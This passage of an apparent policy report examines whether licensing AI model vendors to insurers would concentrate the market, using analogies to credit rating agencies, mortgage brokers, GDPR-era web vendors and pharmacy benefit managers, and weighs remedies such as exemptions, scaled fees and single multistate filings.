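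Other vendors' letters give the argument some support. Milliman, an actuarial firm that has served insurers for more than 75 years, wrote that differing state requirements favor large, established vendors. Milliman is such a vendor, so its claim was not self-serving. ISO and LexisNexis Risk Solutions, two large insurance data suppliers, asked for a single national registration system instead of opposing registration outright. We would expect this from companies that could easily afford to register, although both also deal with insurance regulators routinely and have less to fear from them.

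### Vendors that would rather leave

The associations also feared losing the companies at the other end of the market, the makers of general-purpose models such as ChatGPT. For these companies $300,000 is trivial, but they might be unwilling to disclose how their models work and vouch for uses they cannot see when the sales at stake are a small part of their total.

Microsoft, which offers customers more than 11,000 models, asked the NAIC to exempt general-purpose providers. It explained that a provider often cannot tell whether a customer is an insurer, because many insurers buy software with the model already inside it. The December draft would have required a provider to attest that its model complied with a state's insurance law, and a provider that did not know its model was being used by an insurer could not honestly do so. Microsoft also estimated that US insurers had at least 36,000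 models in production and concluded that registration could not work at that scale. But that estimate counts each insurer's models separately, while the draft would have registered vendors, each of which may supply hundreds of insurers.

Vendors are less certain to leave than the letters suggest. Microsoft wrote that it already gives financial firms audit rights and accepts examination by their regulators, and European supervisors had designated its cloud business for direct oversight three months earlier. The December draft would have required more, since neither arrangement makes a provider register models or attest to compliance with each state's law.

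A license could avoid the problem by applying only to companies that build or adapt a model for insurance decisions. Cedar would need one, but the developer of the general-purpose model it built on would not. Microsoft proposed a similar exemption. A regulator could still test Cedar, because checking 2,000 decisions does not require access to the underlying model. The exemption would leave a gap if Alder Health wrote its own instructions for a general-purpose model and used the model to score requests. No vendor would then hold a license, and patients would have to rely on Alder's liability.

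### Credit rating agencies

The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) use of credit ratings shows how official recognition can protect incumbents. In 1975 the SEC began using ratings in its rules and accepted only those of S&P, Moody's and Fitch, according to Carrier Management (2013). In 2006 Congress created a registration procedure to open the market to other agencies.

Registration changed the market slowly. The three largest agencies issued 98.8 percent of outstanding ratings at the end of 2007 and 96.5 percent at the end of 2012. They still held more than 95 percent at the end of 2018, when six smaller agencies were also registered, according to an SEC report described on Jim Hamilton's blog (2020). *Fitch Holds Lead in ABS Ratings, Kroll Loses Ground* (Bancroft, 2025) reported in September 2025 that the same three dominated ratings of securities backed by vehicle and business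 loans, while five agencies shared the market for mortgage securities.

These figures overstate the effect of the SEC's recognition. The three agencies were well established before 1975, and a count of outstanding ratings includes bonds rated decades ago, so a newcomer's success shows up in it slowly. Buyers' own rules can also favor the big three. An opinion piece in Open Banker pointed out that CalPERS, the largest US public pension fund, accepts only their ratings in several of its investment programs, even though other agencies hold the same federal registration.

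An AI license open to any vendor that passed a test would be much fairer than a list of three approved vendors. But the risk to competition would return if insurers treated the earliest license holders as the only safe choice and wrote that into their purchasing rules. An insurer that has spent a year integrating one vendor's model has little reason to reconsider when another vendor gets its license two years later.

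### Mortgage brokers

States license mortgage brokers, who match borrowers with lenders, under widely varying rules. In *Mortgage Broker Regulations That Matter*, Kleiner and Todd (2007) examined how each requirement related to the number of brokers, their earnings and what happened to borrowers. The Minneapolis Fed called the study the first comprehensive assessment of these rules.

Most requirements had no consistent relationship with these outcomes. The exception was the requirement that a broker post a bond or have a minimum net worth. States with tighter financial requirements had fewer brokers, who earned slightly more. Borrowers there took out fewer subprime mortgages, but a larger share of mortgages carried high interest rates, and foreclosures were more common.

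One would expect that pattern if the requirement kept out competitors but not bad brokers. But states may have tightened their rules because their mortgage markets were already in trouble, which would produce a similar pattern. Kleiner and Todd did not offer a full causal interpretation, and Kleiner (2008) told a Federal Trade Commission audience that the results lacked a clear causal story. He still thought licensing was unlikely to be a "silver bullet" for abuses.

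A state that copied the bond and net-worth requirements from its TPA law into an AI license would be adding the feature that Kleiner and Todd linked to worse results, even though Cedar holds no client funds. Their study provides less evidence about accuracy tests, because none of the rules it examined measured the quality of a broker's loans.

### Web vendors after the EU's privacy law

Websites hire technology vendors to place advertisements, count visitors and load content. The EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on May 25, 2018, which raised the cost and legal risk of handling personal data. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020) tracked the vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after that date.

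Johnson and colleagues found that in the week after enforcement of the GDPR began, websites used 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and the concentration of the vendor market rose by 17 percent. The increase came mainly from vendors that use personal data, and Google's and Facebook's products gained relative share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising vendors, the group that regulators examined most closely.

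This is the best-measured of the three cases, and opponents of licensing could fairly cite it, but it also counts against their preferred alternative. The GDPR made websites answerable for the personal data they shared, much as deployer liability makes Alder answerable for Cedar's score. It did not require vendors to get a license. Websites that faced larger penalties dropped more vendors. So making customers responsible was enough, at least for a few months, to move business from small vendors to large ones.

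The effect on insurers could be slower and last longer. A website can drop a vendor by deleting a few lines of code and add it back as easily once the panic passes. Alder would need months to replace a claims model, so it might not go back to a small vendor it had dropped.

### Administrators, reviewers and pharmacy benefit managers

States charge TPAs and review firms application fees far below $300,000. About 130 review firms held Maryland certificates in 1998, ten years after the state began requiring them, so the requirement evidently left insurers plenty of choice. The count does not show how many more firms would have worked in Maryland without the requirement.

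Hawaii-Western Management Group's objections to Hawaii's 2018 TPA bill are consistent with the findings on mortgage brokers. The company supported a license but opposed the requirements for a bond and audited accounts, which would have cost a small firm proportionately more than a large one.

Mergers explain the concentration among pharmacy benefit managers (PBMs) better than licensing does, because the market became concentrated before most states licensed PBMs. Express Scripts bought its rival Medco in 2012, and UnitedHealth's PBM bought Catamaran in 2015, three years before Arkansas passed its licensing act. The three largest PBMs processed nearly 80 percent of US prescriptions in 2023, according to the Federal Trade Commission.

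Other markets for scores and claims review, including those that EviCore and nH Predict serve, also became concentrated without AI licensing. For about two decades, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored firms that buy home loans, required a FICO score for the mortgages they bought from lenders, which had the same effect as giving FICO an exclusive license.

### Why buyers already prefer large vendors

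Deployer liability gives insurers another reason to buy from big companies. Alder will want an indemnity, a promise by the vendor to cover losses its model causes, and that promise is worth only what the vendor can pay.

Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance each year of a fault that would cost Alder $3 million. A vendor with $200 million in revenue can cover the loss. A start-up with $500,000 in assets would leave $2.5 million uncovered, an expected loss to Alder of $125,000 a year. If both vendors charge $250,000 a year, the start-up would have to halve its price to compete, even if its model were just as accurate. Liability insurance could narrow the difference, but the premiums would add to the cost. A large vendor may also use its bargaining power to refuse an indemnity, in which case Alder bears the loss whichever vendor it chooses.

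A license can help a newcomer. Without one, a start-up with no track record has to persuade each insurer separately that its model works, and few insurers will pay for a 2,000-file test of a company they have never heard of. If the start-up makes fewer errors than an established competitor, one official test with published results would let it show that to every insurer.

ZestyAI, which sells models to insurers, supported the NAIC's framework as a way to make review more consistent. It already had rating organization licenses or their equivalent in nearly every state, and it asked the NAIC to count them toward registration. That would have saved it a cost that unlicensed competitors would still have to pay. Virginia's insurance bureau reported that vendors there can become licensed rate service organizations and file models directly, and that those who do usually want to keep their models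 confidential.

### When many insurers use one model

If licensing reduced the number of vendors, more insurers would share each remaining model. Suppose ten insurers each make 100,000 decisions a year. A sound model wrongly refuses 1 percent of requests, a faulty one wrongly refuses 5 percent, and any model has a 10 percent chance of being faulty in a given year.

| | Ten separate models | One shared model |
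|---|---|---|
| Average wrong refusals a year | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Chance that all ten insurers have a faulty model | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 |
| Wrong refusals when they all do | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Sharing a model concentrates firms' errors in the same year and makes them harder to notice, though it does not raise the average number of errors. If one insurer in ten refuses far more care than the others, its appeals stand out, but if refusals rise at all ten together, an examiner may conclude that doctors have begun requesting treatments with weaker justification.

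People who can apply elsewhere lose more when firms use the same score. A tenant whom one landlord wrongly rejects can try another. If three landlords use separate scores, each wrong about 2 percent of the time and for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three wrongly reject her is 8 in a million. If they use the same score, the chance is 2 in 100. Dunn loses less because she has only one insurer at a time, but changing her plan next year would not help if the new insurer also used Cedar.

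A supplier that many firms share is also hard to shut down without disrupting them. In February 2024 a cyberattack shut down Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth company that handled about 15 billion health care transactions a year. Hospitals and pharmacies across the country could not bill insurers normally for weeks. Withdrawing a faulty model that most insurers used could cause similar disruption.

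Concentration has some advantages. One examination covers more patients, one repair fixes the model for every insurer, and a vendor with more revenue can spend more on testing. If the extra testing cut the chance of a fault from 10 percent to 5 percent, the shared model in the table would average 12,000 wrong refusals a year instead of 14,000.

The number of licensed vendors can also overstate how independent they are. Twenty vendors might all build on one general-purpose model, and a change to it could shift all their scores on the same day. If a license exempted the company that made the model, nobody would see this dependence unless each vendor had to name the model it used. APCIA noted that many vendors rely on platforms they cannot fully document, but those vendors can still name the platforms.

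### Remedies for small vendors

An exemption for small vendors removes their licensing costs but leaves the patients whose claims they decide without the protection of licensing. The InsurTech Council suggested exempting vendors that serve only a few insurers, perhaps five to ten, and those that earn less than a quarter of their revenue from insurance. But a vendor that serves five insurers could decide claims for tens of millions of people, and the revenue test would exempt Microsoft but not a start-up that sold only to insurers. A threshold based on the number of decisions, such as 10,000 a year, would track the harm more closely, although a vendor near the threshold might split its business between two companies to stay under it.

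The Committee of Annuity Insurers proposed exempting models that regulators had already examined in use at insurers. The exemption would avoid disruption, but it would favor incumbents more than any other remedy would, because newcomers would have to pass a test that their established competitors had not taken.

Scaling duties to risk keeps small vendors regulated at a lower cost. The District of Columbia did this for mortgage brokers, whose required bonds in 1999 ranged from $12,500 to $200,000 depending on the total value of the loans they had brokered the year before, according to a table published by the Minneapolis Fed. A state could examine the $1 million vendor every fifth year, which would cut its average cost to $60,000 a year. Or it could charge 30 cents a decision. The small vendor would then pay about $10,000 a year, Cedar $300,000 and the $200 million vendor $2 million, or 1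 percent of revenue for each. Under the fee, large vendors would pay for tests of their competitors, and would no doubt object. Less frequent examinations would let a faulty model run longer, and raising the penalty to compensate would not deter a company that has little to lose.

A single filing valid in every state would help vendors of all sizes. If 20 states each ran their own 2,000-file examination, even Cedar would owe $6 million a year, a fifth of its revenue. A single filing would cut that to $300,000. But states would give up some control, because a vendor could choose the most lenient state to examine it, and that state's mistakes would spread to the rest. States could easily share an accuracy test, since a wrong refusal of stroke rehabilitation is much the same in Ohio as in Oregon. Each state would still have to check compliance with its own rules, such as those on which traffic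 violations an insurer may count.

A provisional license could let a start-up begin work before it met every requirement. Hawaii's TPA law similarly requires a smaller bond in the first two years. A state might let a new vendor score up to 10,000 requests a year for two years, provided that a physician reviewed every low-scoring file without seeing the score. These reviews would produce the test data the full license requires, and the vendor's customers would pay for much of the checking as part of their ordinary work. But during those two years, patients' requests would be scored by a model that nobody had independently tested. Officials might also hesitate to refuse a full license to a company that several insurers already depended on.

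Under voluntary registration, which ACLI preferred and the NAIC's July 2026 draft adopted, a vendor that doesn't want to register pays nothing, but vendors with something to hide can also decline. Registration may still become compulsory in practice for small vendors. If regulators looked harder at insurers that used unapproved vendors, as AHIP proposed, a cautious insurer would buy only from the approved list. A start-up would then have to register to make a sale and pay the same $300,000 as under a compulsory license, while a vendor whose customers were already locked in could stay off the list.
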